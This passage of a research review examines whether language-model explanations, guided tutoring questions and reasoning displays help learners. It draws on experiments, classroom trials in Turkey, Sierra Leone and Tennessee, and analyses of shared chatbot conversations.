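| Missing-side question | 66% | 64% | 60% | 66% |
| Combined question | 46% | 41% | 36% | 42% |
| Practice time (minutes) | 6.8 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 13.3 |
| "Prepared me well" (1 to 6) | 3.80 | 3.85 | 4.14 | 4.67 |
| "Feedback was helpful" (1 to 6) | 4.18 | 4.43 | 4.77 | 5.03 |
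| Frustration (1 to 6) | 3.13 | 3.23 | 3.05 | 2.53 |

The percentages are shares of the available points, with credit for partly correct equations. A learner who ignored the gates, dividers and prices and always wrote the plain perimeter would have scored 33% on the harder versions of the practice problems, so none of the groups had mastered the material.

Explaining the answer did not reliably improve scores on these questions (*p* = .094). The significance test compared the answer-only group with the other three groups combined, including the one that answered guiding questions. The two groups that only read explanations averaged 45%, which was 4 points more than the answer-only group (rough 95% confidence interval −5 to 13 points). Reading an explanation may have had no effect, or it may have helped by a useful amount that the experiment was too small to detect.

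Personalised explanations did not improve on generic ones either. Learners who received the personalised ones scored 6 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Asher and colleagues note that the personal comments were added to the generic explanation, so they may have been redundant or given learners more to read.

### The gain from guided correction

On the same three questions, the guided group scored 9 points (0.24 standard deviations) higher than the two groups that read explanations. The difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = .048), and its plausible range is from almost nothing to about 18 points. Asher and colleagues had predicted no benefit before they collected the data. Guided questions gave no clear advantage on the other two test questions.

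Guided practice also took nearly twice as long. The answer-only group finished all three practice problems in 6.8 minutes, so its members could have done almost three more in the extra six and a half minutes. The researchers expect guided correction to still work better for beginners if everyone has the same time, but they have not tested this. Learners didn't seem to mind the extra time, since the guided group found practice less frustrating and more interesting than the groups that read explanations.

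The tutor made learners try again, broke the problem into smaller questions, responded to their particular mistakes and encouraged them. Each of these might have helped, and a program without a language model could do some of them, for example by asking learners to retry until they answer correctly.

Learners in the guided group corrected 131 of their 206 errors with the tutor's help. Those who corrected more errors did better on the test, even among learners with the same number of correct first attempts. Correcting mistakes may have helped them learn, but people who learn quickly would also correct more of their mistakes.

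### Experiments that favour explanations

The best evidence that people can learn from a model's explanations comes from two experiments in *Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023). Participants practised mathematics problems at secondary-school level with different kinds of help, then answered similar new questions without any. The first experiment had about 1,200 participants. Some saw only the correct answer to each practice problem, and others also saw an explanation from GPT-4. The researchers also varied whether people had to try each problem before or after seeing this help.

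People who saw explanations learned more than those who saw only answers. The benefit was largest for people who had tried the problem first, but explanations also helped those who read them before trying. Kumar and colleagues found that participants used the strategies from the explanations to solve the test questions. This makes it less likely that the explanations worked only by making people try harder.

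Some participants saw GPT-4's standard explanations, and others saw explanations from GPT-4 instructed to act like a human tutor. In one example, the standard explanation gave a correct but obscure formula, while the tutor version suggested choosing a value for an unspecified number in the problem, a technique that is easier to remember and to use on another problem. The tutor version appeared to help slightly more, but the evidence for this difference was weak.

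*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) compared a model's help with help written by people. The 274 online participants took a three-question test in algebra or statistics, practised on five problems and took the same test again. During practice, one group had no hints, another had hints written by university students with tutoring experience, and a third had worked solutions from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). The researchers got these solutions by simply giving ChatGPT the problem, so the solutions closely resemble the reasoning that a chatbot's user would see.

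Only the ChatGPT group improved significantly more than the group without hints. The ChatGPT and human-hint groups did not differ significantly, which is the basis for the word "equivalent" in the title. But with about 90 people per group, the experiment would probably have missed any difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, so it doesn't show that the two kinds of help are equally good.

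The human tutors could break a problem into several hints and smaller questions, whereas ChatGPT gave a complete solution. The comparison group had no hints, so the gain from ChatGPT's solutions includes any benefit from seeing the answer at the end. Asher et al. and Kumar et al. examined what an explanation adds once the learner knows the correct answer.

### Why the results differ

The results may conflict less than they seem to. Asher and colleagues compared reading explanations with seeing only answers, and their estimate is uncertain enough to allow for a modest benefit from reading explanations. The first experiment by Kumar and colleagues had three times as many participants. Asher and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis which found that people usually learn more from feedback with an explanation than from the correct answer alone.

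The answer alone may also have taught more in the fence experiment. The equation 2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500 shows nearly all of the reasoning behind it, and a learner who wrote *x* + 2*y* = 500 can compare the two and see that both *x* sides remain and that the gate takes away 10 feet. The answer to a standardised-test problem is often a single number that doesn't show the method, so an explanation can add much more.

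Asher and colleagues suggest a different reason, that beginners may not know enough to use an explanation. Their participants had all just failed a basic problem of the same kind. But research on the worked-example effect found that beginners gain the most from studying solutions. Scores on the screening problem did not change how much explanations helped, but this is weak evidence because the researchers had excluded everyone who solved it. To settle the question, an experiment would need to give the same explanations to beginners and to people who already know part of the method.

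The order of attempt and explanation can't account for the difference. Everyone in the fence experiment tried each problem before receiving feedback. Kumar and colleagues found the largest benefit with this order, so if order were the main reason for the different results, explanations should have helped more in the fence experiment.

The amount of practice may matter too. Learners saw only one fence with a gate before being tested on a fence with two gates. They might need to see the general method explained in several problems to separate it from the details of one yard.

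### Felt learning and test results

Learners tend to like explanations, whether or not they learn from them. In the fence experiment, the three groups that received some kind of explanation rated the feedback 0.45 standard deviations more effective than the answer-only group did, and rated how much they had learned 0.33 standard deviations higher. These figures include the guided group, which gave the highest ratings. For the two groups that only read explanations, the published averages imply smaller differences of about 0.33 standard deviations for effectiveness and 0.15 for how much they felt they had learned, and the second difference could easily be chance.

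Learners' ratings of how well prepared they felt did not closely match their test scores. Those who read the generic explanation felt about as well prepared as the answer-only group, yet scored 7 points higher on the harder versions of the practice problems. Those who read the personalised explanation felt better prepared than either of the other groups but scored only 1 point higher than the answer-only group. All of these gaps could be due to chance, but they are a reason not to choose between two explanations by asking learners which one taught them more.

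Individual learners' judgements also predicted their test scores only roughly. The judgements had a correlation of 0.31 with scores on the three main test questions, compared with 0.58 for the number of practice problems solved at the first attempt. A learner, or a company that runs a tutoring program, would do better to count correct first attempts than to rely on the learner's impression.

On average, however, these learners were not overconfident. Just before the test they predicted a score of 47 out of 100, and they earned about 48% of the available points. If they were predicting only fully correct answers, which were rarer, they overestimated somewhat. Participants in the study with law-school admission problems, by contrast, overestimated their scores by about two problems in ten. People in the fence experiment had tried every problem themselves and seen whether they were right, which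 may have kept their expectations realistic. Participants in the law-school study could get the model's help with every problem and had no such test of their own ability.

Kumar and colleagues found that explanations made participants feel they had learned more and made the test problems seem easier. Test performance also improved, so this feeling was accurate. People's sense of how much they have learned can therefore be right, but a test is needed to check it.

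Adewumi, Simistira Liwicki and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of MEGA*, had university students compare a model's guided questions with its step-by-step solutions. On the harder of two sets of problems, students judged the guided questions better for learning in 47.5% of cases and the solutions better in 26.7%. These judgements agree with the ratings in the fence experiment, but the students took no test afterwards.

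### When the learner writes the reasoning

A program can also ask learners to write the reasoning themselves and use the model to comment on it. *Practice Less, Explain More* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 92 American adults who practised introductory calculus for an hour. Everyone had to keep trying each problem until they got it right. One group then went straight to the next problem. A second group first had to pick the correct explanation from three options, and a third had to write an explanation, which a model graded and commented on.

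For example, one problem concerned a function that is continuous at a point (its graph has no break there) but not differentiable (it has no single slope there). The learner in the paper's example first explained this with "Because it is what it is". After the model's feedback, the learner mentioned a sharp corner. The model replied that the slopes on the two sides of the corner don't match. It also showed a complete explanation, as it always did after two unsuccessful attempts. The learner's third attempt nearly copied the explanation's first sentence.

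| | No explanation | Menu | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 29 | 35 | 28 |
| Practice problems completed | 58.9 | 43.8 | 16.9 |
| Score before practice | 75.2% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| Score after practice | 84.6% | 81.3% | 85.2% |

People who wrote explanations improved as much as people who wrote none, although they completed less than a third as many problems. They may therefore have learned more from each problem, but writing took so much longer that they had not improved more after an hour. The experiment was small, and the difference between these groups, adjusted for earlier scores, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −7 to 9 points.

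Writing explanations appeared to help with one kind of new problem. Some test questions asked whether a function was differentiable at a point but left out a slope that learners needed to decide, so the correct answer was "Not enough information". On these questions, learners who had practised writing explanations wrote ones that scored 11.9 points higher than those of learners who had not (*p* = .030), but they did not choose the correct option significantly more often.

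This finding is interesting because the questions required people to notice that something was missing, which readers of displayed reasoning often fail to do. But it was one of several outcomes the researchers tested, and a model graded the explanations on the same scale it had used during practice. Learners who had spent an hour writing for this grader may have learned what earned high scores. Chen and colleagues also note that they can't separate the effect of writing from that of the model's feedback or the complete explanations it showed.

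Over half of the people who passed the screening question dropped out before the end. The dropout rate was similar in all three groups, so it probably did not bias the comparison much. However, the high dropout suggests that the results come from unusually persistent learners, who may be more willing than most to write and revise an explanation after every problem.

### What errors cost learners

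All of this assumes that the model's explanations are correct, but they sometimes contain mistakes. A mistake probably harms the learner more if it affects the method. In the fence problem, an explanation might reach 2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500 and then wrongly simplify it to 2*x* + 2*y* = 490 instead of 510. A learner could still use the same method on the next fence. But a learner taught that a gate removes a whole side would get every similar problem wrong.

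In their second experiment, Kumar and colleagues gave some participants explanations that contained arithmetic errors and ended in wrong answers. These participants gained less on the later test than people who had read correct explanations, but more than people who had seen only the correct answers. The researchers conclude that some kinds of error may do less harm than people have assumed. Since the faulty explanations could still show a useful strategy, we can learn little from this result about explanations that teach a wrong concept.

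Steinbach and colleagues tested 252 learners on twelve mathematics problems. Learners who received entirely correct feedback improved more between a first test and an identical second one than learners who received no feedback. So did learners whose feedback contained an error every time. Learners whose feedback was wrong half the time did not show a significant improvement.

Learners noticed at least some of the errors, because they rated the feedback as less accurate when more of it was wrong. Those who always received faulty feedback were also more confused and took longer than those who received none. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners spotted the mistakes, which made them think harder. If so, feedback that is wrong only half the time could be worse because learners can't tell when to distrust it. But with only about 60 people per group, the pattern could also be chance.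 Even if it is real, learners are likely to meet tutors that err occasionally, which are very different from one that is always wrong.

The results are much less reassuring for the statistics chatbot that Li and colleagues programmed to make factual errors. Learners seldom reported the errors and did much worse on the practice problems. They still had the chatbot while solving these problems, so the scores don't measure what they could do later without help. The researchers still conclude that undetected errors harmed learning outcomes and learners' belief in their own ability. The study was quasi-experimental, meaning that the researchers did not fully control who was in which condition, so existing differences between learners could explain some of the results.

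According to Stevens, errors lowered practice scores more among participants who knew less about statistics beforehand, and among women. Non-native English speakers and people with less experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors, while people who trusted the chatbot less reported them more often. Tiffany Li, who led the study, suggests that teachers might introduce chatbots only after students have learned the basics. That would protect beginners from errors they can't recognise, but it would withhold explanations at the stage when, according to research on worked solutions, they are most useful. Teachers could instead give beginners explanations that someone has already checked.

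Learners who are more suspicious of a chatbot do not necessarily learn more. In a later study by Li and colleagues, a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty led learners to adopt fewer of its wrong replies but had mixed effects on learning. Shorter replies helped learners detect faulty logic but did not lead them to consult other resources more often. The researchers argue that a warning needs to be credible, and that learners who stop relying on the chatbot need another way to stay engaged with the material.

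## School trials and records of ordinary use

In the learning experiments, researchers decided when participants saw an explanation, whereas students who have a chatbot choose whether to ask for one, whether to read it and whether to try the problem first. School trials reflect these choices, sometimes over months or years. But the trials compare whole products, which differ in much more than the reasoning they show, so they provide only indirect evidence about the effects of showing reasoning.

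### Full solutions and hints in Turkish maths classes

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 secondary-school students in Turkey. During practice sessions, one group used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT and would solve problems on request. A second group used GPT Tutor, which, according to Knowledge at Wharton, included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. Both tools ran on GPT-4. A third group used traditional resources without AI. The sessions covered about 15% of the maths curriculum in each of three school years.

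*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that GPT Base improved performance during practice by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%, compared with the group without AI. When students later took an exam without help, those who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the group without AI. GPT Tutor's hints largely prevented this loss, but students who had used it did no better on the exam than the group without AI, despite their much larger gain during practice.

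The exam results don't establish that reading a model's solutions harms learning. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes students copying flawed answers from GPT Base onto their practice sheets without fully understanding the material. Those students may never have read the steps. In the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, GPT-4's explanations helped even people who saw them before trying a problem. The two Turkish systems also differed in more than whether they gave answers. GPT Tutor had input from teachers, which may have made its help more accurate.

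Records from a commercial learning platform give similar results. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with maths problems over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It compares problems that are more and less susceptible to AI, under different levels of supervision, and concludes that AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and how much they learned from them. This design can't show whether students read a chatbot's steps or only copied the result.

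### Explanations on request

Unrestricted access does not always lower later scores. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half of the sessions allowed AI and provided a ChatGPT account. Everyone then took a short test without help, and another a week later.

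Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those without it on the first test and 3.9 points higher on the second. About 70% of the students with access used it. The conversation logs show that 56% of the students with access asked ChatGPT to explain concepts, while 29% asked it to draft text. Contractor and Reyes classed 61% of the AI users as working with the model, 9% as having it do the work for them, and 27% as doing both. The students who had AI do the work submitted better essays in the first session, but their advantage had disappeared a week later, when they had to write without it. Students chose how to use AI, so the comparison may partly reflect differences between the students.

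Several things could explain why these students gained while the GPT Base group lost. The college experiment gave everyone the same amount of time and paid them according to performance, so students had less reason to rush. Its tests also covered facts and concepts, which a student can pick up from an explanation. Solving equations takes practice, which a student misses by copying the solution.

The comparison group matters too. In *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues (2026) had 14- and 15-year-olds at seven English schools study two history passages, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban Missile Crisis. Every student used a chatbot for one passage. For the other, one group took notes, and a second group took notes and used the chatbot. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and had instructions to define words, explain concepts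 or summarise the passage. Students therefore saw explanations of a text but no derivations.

The students took a test three days later, which they had not expected. The analysis covers 344 of them.

| | Chatbot (first group) | Notes (first group) | Chatbot (second group) | Chatbot and notes (second group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering facts (of 20) | 8.83 | 10.80 | 8.95 | 9.68 |
| Comprehension (of 12) | 4.00 | 4.89 | 3.80 | 4.11 |

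Students who took notes scored higher on both measures than those who used the chatbot. Students who did both also scored higher than those who used only the chatbot, but by a smaller margin. The trial had no group that only read the passages, so it can't show whether the chatbot helped or hindered learning compared with reading alone. It does show that students who ask for explanations instead of taking notes are likely to remember less. One plausible reason is that taking notes requires students to put the material into their own words, much like the self-explanation that helped pupils in Chi's research.

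### Tutors that ask questions

Two large tutoring trials tested systems that mostly withheld the solution. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the British maths platform Eedi, describes a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five schools. When a student got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform offered either a pre-written hint about that mistake or a text chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a human working alone or LearnLM, Google's teaching model, supervised by a human.

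LearnLM was instructed to ask questions that would lead students to find their own mistakes. It also received the question the student had missed, the student's answer and an explanation of the likely misconception. A human tutor approved, edited or replaced each message before the student saw it. The platform presented the tutor as human, according to a later review of the trial.

| Share of students who succeeded | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
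|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any further question on the topic | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

LearnLM's advantage over the written hint fell from about 28 percentage points on the repeated question to 10 on the next topic. The last row is the best evidence of learning, because a student can correct an answer straight after a chat without understanding much. On that measure, LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 points (95% interval −1.4 to 12.4), so the two may be equally good.

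The tutors approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 messages without changes. They edited messages most often for pacing, because LearnLM kept asking questions after students had lost patience or already understood. The paper reports five factual errors, or 0.1% of all messages. But the tutors found these by reviewing the messages they had edited or rewritten, so the count leaves out any errors in messages they had approved unchanged. A guiding question also makes fewer claims than a full derivation, so it is less likely to contain an error.

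*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by the LearnLM team and Fab AI, reports a larger trial without this supervision. The trial enrolled 1,763 students in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. Half the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in about half their lessons for eight weeks. Pairs of students shared a device, and their teachers set the goals, wrote the opening prompts and led a discussion afterwards. These classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a maths test than classes with ordinary lessons (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49).

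Guiding questions made up 76.4% of Gemini's messages and direct solutions 2.1%. Getting the answer was the students' main aim in only 5% of conversations. The trial suggests that teachers can organise productive lessons around a model's questions, but the pair work, devices and planned discussions may have contributed as much to the gain. Teachers in both groups had the same training, so training does not explain the difference. Students who were already good at maths gained more.

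### A tutor that students seldom consulted

Students in Sierra Leone used Gemini as part of the lesson, whereas students in a Tennessee trial had to choose to talk to an AI tutor. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes this two-year trial at 18 middle schools, where students with low maths scores attend remedial sessions. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two year groups to practise during these sessions on Khan Academy, a website with exercises and videos. Students could open the site's AI tutor, Khanmigo, with one click. The other year groups had their usual remedial lessons, which in most schools included maths software without an AI tutor.

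Khanmigo offered hints, questions and step-by-step prompts about the current problem rather than answers. When one student asked what "perpendicular" meant, the tutor explained that perpendicular lines meet at a right angle and asked the student to find some in the picture. A student who wrote that an angle was 60 degrees had to say how they knew. Students saw short explanations of single points and had to supply much of the reasoning themselves.

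The programme raised maths scores by about 0.06 standard deviations per school year, averaged over both years. The estimate was 0.02 for the first year, which could easily be chance, and 0.08 for the second. These figures include students who had left the remedial sessions. For students who took part for the whole second year, Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.14. Khan, the site's founder, emphasises this figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. It assumes that students stop benefiting once they leave the sessions, so it is too high if some of the benefit lasts.

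Little of this gain seems to have come from the tutor. Students gained about as much per hour of practice as earlier research had found for Khan Academy without AI. Students in the programme who mastered more skills improved more, but chatting more with Khanmigo was not associated with greater improvement once the researchers accounted for skills mastered.

The logs suggest why. In the second year, 96% of students with access sent Khanmigo at least one message, but the median student did so in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. The messages were mostly brief:

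| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| Short answer to Khanmigo's question, without explanation | 39.4% |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal effort, such as "idk" or asking for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task | 9.3% |

Students may have given short answers because the tutor asked for the next number, not because they were lazy. But few asked about something they did not understand, even though the tutor could have explained it. The issue, Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, is that most students don't use the program as a tutor.

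In January 2026, Khan Academy set the tutor's chat window to open automatically, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to the tutor. They counted only messages students sent, so a student who read the text in the window without replying was counted as not having used the tutor.

Other evidence also shows low use when students have to take the initiative. LA School Report describes a Stanford study in which students averaged about two minutes a week with an AI tutor in one district and five in another, although the programme called for two 30-minute sessions. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in the same Tennessee district that varied whether students had an AI tutor and whether they had to use it after a mistake. The AI's help made students more likely to get the next question right, but its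 effect on a test a week later was small and uncertain. The most promising results came from building the tutor into exercises that required several correct answers in a row.

A product's explanations can therefore be good and still teach little, because few students ask for them. Average results from such a trial are very weak evidence of how reading an explanation affects a student.

### How often users question an answer

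Records of ordinary chatbot conversations show how people respond to answers when nobody has set them a task. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 answers from two public collections, each paired with the user's next message. ShareChat contains conversations that users of several chatbots chose to publish, and WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share for research.

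An open-weight model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, sorted the replies. *Checking* means asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?" *Challenging* means disputing the answer or proposing a correction. *Accepting* means carrying on without doing either. About a quarter fitted none of these categories, sometimes because the answer contained no checkable claim.

Of the remaining 368,644 replies, 28.7% checked or challenged the answer (30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat). These figures are approximate because a model labelled the replies. In a sample, a human reviewer agreed with 89% of the model's "checking" labels, 92% of its "challenging" labels and 81% of its "accepting" labels. Nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed.

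Questioning was concentrated in some conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five relevant replies, users questioned about 70% or more of the answers. Such conversations were more common when users wanted technical help (14.0%) or information (12.4%) than when they wanted help with writing (5.2%). People may question technical answers more than writing because they can test them, for example by running code and seeing whether it produces an error message.

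Biswas and Lin also looked at which features of an answer came before a check or a challenge. For each feature, the table compares the odds of checking or challenging, rather than accepting, when the feature was present with the odds when it was absent. A value of 1.28 for challenges means that the odds of a challenge rather than an acceptance were 28% higher when the feature was present. The researchers adjusted for topic, model, answer length and position in the conversation.

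| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Advice to verify | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Expression of uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Reasoning trace, both collections | 1.21 | 1.28 |
| Reasoning trace, ShareChat | 1.32 | 1.50 |
| Reasoning trace, WildChat | 0.99 | 0.86 |

Users checked answers slightly more often when the answers expressed uncertainty, which fits the experiments in which hedged wording made people less confident in an answer. But the association was weak, and in conversations about technical help, users challenged uncertain answers less often.

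In ShareChat, users challenged answers more often when the record included a trace of the model's reasoning, but in WildChat they did so less often. Reading the trace might help users find errors. Or people might turn on a reasoning mode for harder questions, where the model errs more often, or those who use this mode might be more critical anyway. The two collections also come from different products and preserve different parts of the screen. The records don't show whether anyone read the trace, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

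Users often had little to check an answer against. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The first figure is probably too high, because in a small review, about a third of the phrases counted as appeals to authority were something else. Some products display sources that the published records leave out. Even so, a user who wanted evidence would often have had to ask the chatbot, which could have produced further arguments for a wrong answer.

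### Why a silent user may not be a trusting one

Users did not necessarily trust the other 71.3% of answers. Suppose three people ask a chatbot when the last train leaves. The first checks the answer on the railway's website, finds that it is right and asks the chatbot about tickets. The record counts this person as accepting the answer, although they checked it. The second finds that the answer is wrong and closes the chat without replying, so the analysis excludes the answer. The third asks "Are you sure?", gets a yes and misses the train. The record counts this person as checking, although they relied entirely on the chatbot.

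Silence can also mean that the answer didn't matter to the user, or that the user gave up. Conversation records therefore measure how often people question an answer within the chat, but researchers can't calculate rates of over-reliance from them without knowing which answers were wrong and what users did next. People who publish their conversations or agree to share them may also differ from other users. Some may publish a conversation because they caught the chatbot in a mistake, which would raise the share of challenges in the records.

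The same problem affects any attempt to measure how often people read displayed reasoning. The conversation records do not include whether a user opened the reasoning panel. A company such as Google, which has said that few people read Gemini's reasoning, could count how often its users open the panel. But people may open it without reading, and products that display the reasoning automatically may have no clicks to count. Time on screen would be more informative, though a person can leave a panel open while doing something else.

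### What students and teachers say

Students' opinions of these tools often differ from their results. In the English trial, students rated the chatbot as more helpful than note-taking for understanding and learning a passage, but they later remembered less of it. Of the students who had tried both, 42% preferred the chatbot and 27% note-taking. Those who preferred the chatbot mostly said that it helped them understand, answered their questions and was easy to use. The test came three days later, so the chatbot may still have helped at the time. When asked how well they had done, students gave similar ratings for both activities. PsyPost also reports a significant mismatch in the Turkish trial between how much students thought they had learned and how they performed.

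The American undergraduates judged the average effect better. Those who had used AI in the experiment predicted roughly the benefit that Contractor and Reyes measured, while those who had not overestimated it. Most students also said that the effect of AI on learning depends on how a person uses it. Even so, the logs show that 36% of the AI users had ChatGPT do at least some of the work for them.

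Teachers' comments should also be compared with what they did. The LearnLM team interviewed five supervising tutors, who all praised the model's questions, and one was disappointed to get a session without its suggestions. Yet the tutors as a group changed or replaced about one message in four before a student saw it. They had time to read each message and were responsible for what it said, but a teacher whose whole class is using a chatbot cannot review every reply.

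## Experiments that change how reasoning is shown

Few readers can check a model's reasoning as carefully as the supervising tutors checked its messages. Researchers have therefore looked for displays that make errors easier to find, mark doubtful passages, put evidence beside the answer or make people think before they accept it. A good display should make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than just more suspicious.

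### Interactive solutions

Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned 125 undergraduates to four displays of step-by-step solutions. One of their example problems is to find the area, in square feet, of a bathroom with 10 six-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length. The solution calculates the side lengths, 5 and 10 feet, and multiplies them to get 50.

The plain display shows the solution as a few lines of text. The interactive steps appear one at a time, and the reader moves through them with buttons. A panel on the left keeps the question and a summary of its numbers in view, and each quantity has the same colour wherever it appears. The program-like display also has the panel, but writes the solution as lines of simple code, such as "width = 10 × 6 ÷ 12", with a list of current values that changes as the reader steps through. The interactive graph puts the tile counts, side lengths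 and area in boxes, joined by arrows that show which numbers are calculated from which.

| | Plain text | Interactive steps | Program-like | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions judged correctly | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Faulty step identified | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Seconds per solution | 64.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 57.9 |

All three interactive displays scored higher than plain text on both accuracy measures. The differences in accuracy among the three could be due to chance, as could the differences in time.

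Nine of the ten solutions were flawed, so students could score well just by being suspicious. The share of solutions judged correctly therefore doesn't establish that they got better at telling flawed solutions from sound ones. Each student saw only one correct solution, so there were only about 31 judgements of correct solutions per display, too few to measure false alarms well. The share of faulty steps identified is better evidence, because a suspicious student who guesses still has to pick the right step from among four to seven. The graph probably helped students find errors, but it might also have made them reject more sound solutions.

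The experiment can't show which feature helped, because the interactive displays had a problem summary, colour-coding and buttons or arrows, while the plain text had none of these. A tutoring company might get much of the benefit by keeping the question and its numbers beside the solution. Zhou and colleagues report the same test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, which is probably a copying mistake.

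The students took part in a classroom, but for only one session, and the problems were far below their level. They also knew they were looking for errors. A pupil who is still learning to convert inches to feet and assumes the solution is right may not benefit in the same way.

### Reasoning that users can edit

A short solution can be graphed in a few boxes, but a full trace can run to thousands of words. In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) built a prototype called Hippo that turns a long trace from DeepSeek-R1 into a branching diagram of topics. Users can add, change or delete points. Hippo also pauses to prompt users for information the model doesn't have, such as a traveller's budget. R1 then writes its answer from the edited reasoning. Prompting for missing information could prevent errors that checking would not reveal, such as those caused by the missing score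 in the hiring experiment.

Sixteen people used Hippo for one personal dilemma and an editable text version of the reasoning for another. One dilemma was whether to step in when fiercely independent parents can no longer manage their money. On seven-point scales, participants rated their control over the reasoning at an average of 5.75 with Hippo and 4.19 with text. They also found the reasoning easier to understand with Hippo (6.44 against 5.19) and felt more aware of its assumptions (6.25 against 4.69).

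Participants also felt more confident in their decisions, but the dilemmas had no right answer, so the study can't show whether the decisions were better. Hippo didn't clearly make people more suspicious either. Seven participants said they read the final answer more cautiously after using it, and seven said less cautiously.

People seldom edited the reasoning unless Hippo prompted them with a question. With the text version, only four added their own experiences or opinions. Eleven of the 16 participants said they rarely or never read a model's reasoning in ordinary use, and one began to doubt the model because of the frequent requests for confirmation. Designers might therefore do better to ask users for one or two missing facts than to let them edit the whole trace.

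Two participants later tried Hippo on questions of their own. One, a neuroscientist, found it engaging to follow up on points in the diagram, but partway through felt the question had been answered and wanted to skip to the end.

### Self-contained steps

In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had the model state the goal, assumptions and result of each step, so a reader can check the step without remembering the rest of the solution. Clicking on a step highlights the earlier steps it depends on. A reader who finds a mistake can comment on that step, and the model rewrites the solution from there.

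In an online experiment, 80 people each judged four solutions to school maths problems, two right and two wrong. The model had made the errors itself. Some participants saw the self-contained steps, and the others saw ordinary step-by-step text.

| | Self-contained steps | Ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 37 | 43 |
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
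| Trust (1 to 7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Participants who noticed a wrong solution | 13 | 24 |
| Corrections that succeeded, among those participants | 36% | 60% |

People found the self-contained steps easier to use and more useful. However, they did somewhat worse at judging and correcting the solutions, though both differences could be due to chance.

Of the 37 participants who saw self-contained steps, 24 noticed neither wrong solution, so this group accepted at least 65% of the wrong solutions. The group that saw ordinary steps accepted at most about 65%, because otherwise its overall accuracy would have been lower. The new format therefore did not make these participants more suspicious, and it may have made them more likely to accept wrong solutions.

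Schröppel suggests that length cancelled out the benefit, since the self-contained solutions were about three times as long. This could also help explain why the results were worse than those of Zhou and colleagues, whose displays only rearranged the same steps. But the two experiments differed in other ways, including the source of the errors and how many solutions were wrong.

Schröppel excluded about a third of the recruits, either for failing attention checks or for repeatedly copying text from the problems or solutions. The copying rule was meant to stop people from using outside tools. Ordinary users can paste a solution into a calculator or another chatbot, so they may catch errors that these participants missed.

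### Statements of uncertainty

A system can also leave its reasoning as it is and tell readers how much to trust it. Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested this in a 2024 experiment, *I'm Not Sure, But...*. According to *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), people relied less on wrong answers when the model began with "I'm not sure, but...", while an impersonal phrase about "an uncertainty" was less effective. In a 2025 review of this and similar studies, Kim and colleagues concluded that only some kinds of uncertainty information help people rely on models appropriately. Wording that matches the model's own confidence looked promising in the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues.

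A single phrase can't show which part of an answer is doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues tested more detailed displays with 192 people in the United States, who answered eight hard medical questions online. Participants saw a response from GPT-4o-mini to each question, and half of the responses were correct. They could also open links or search the web.

One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a percentage for the whole response. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, each with its own percentage. The last group saw red shading behind the words the model had assigned a low probability.

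| | No uncertainty | Whole response | Each argument | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Difference (points) | 31.0 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 31.3 |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

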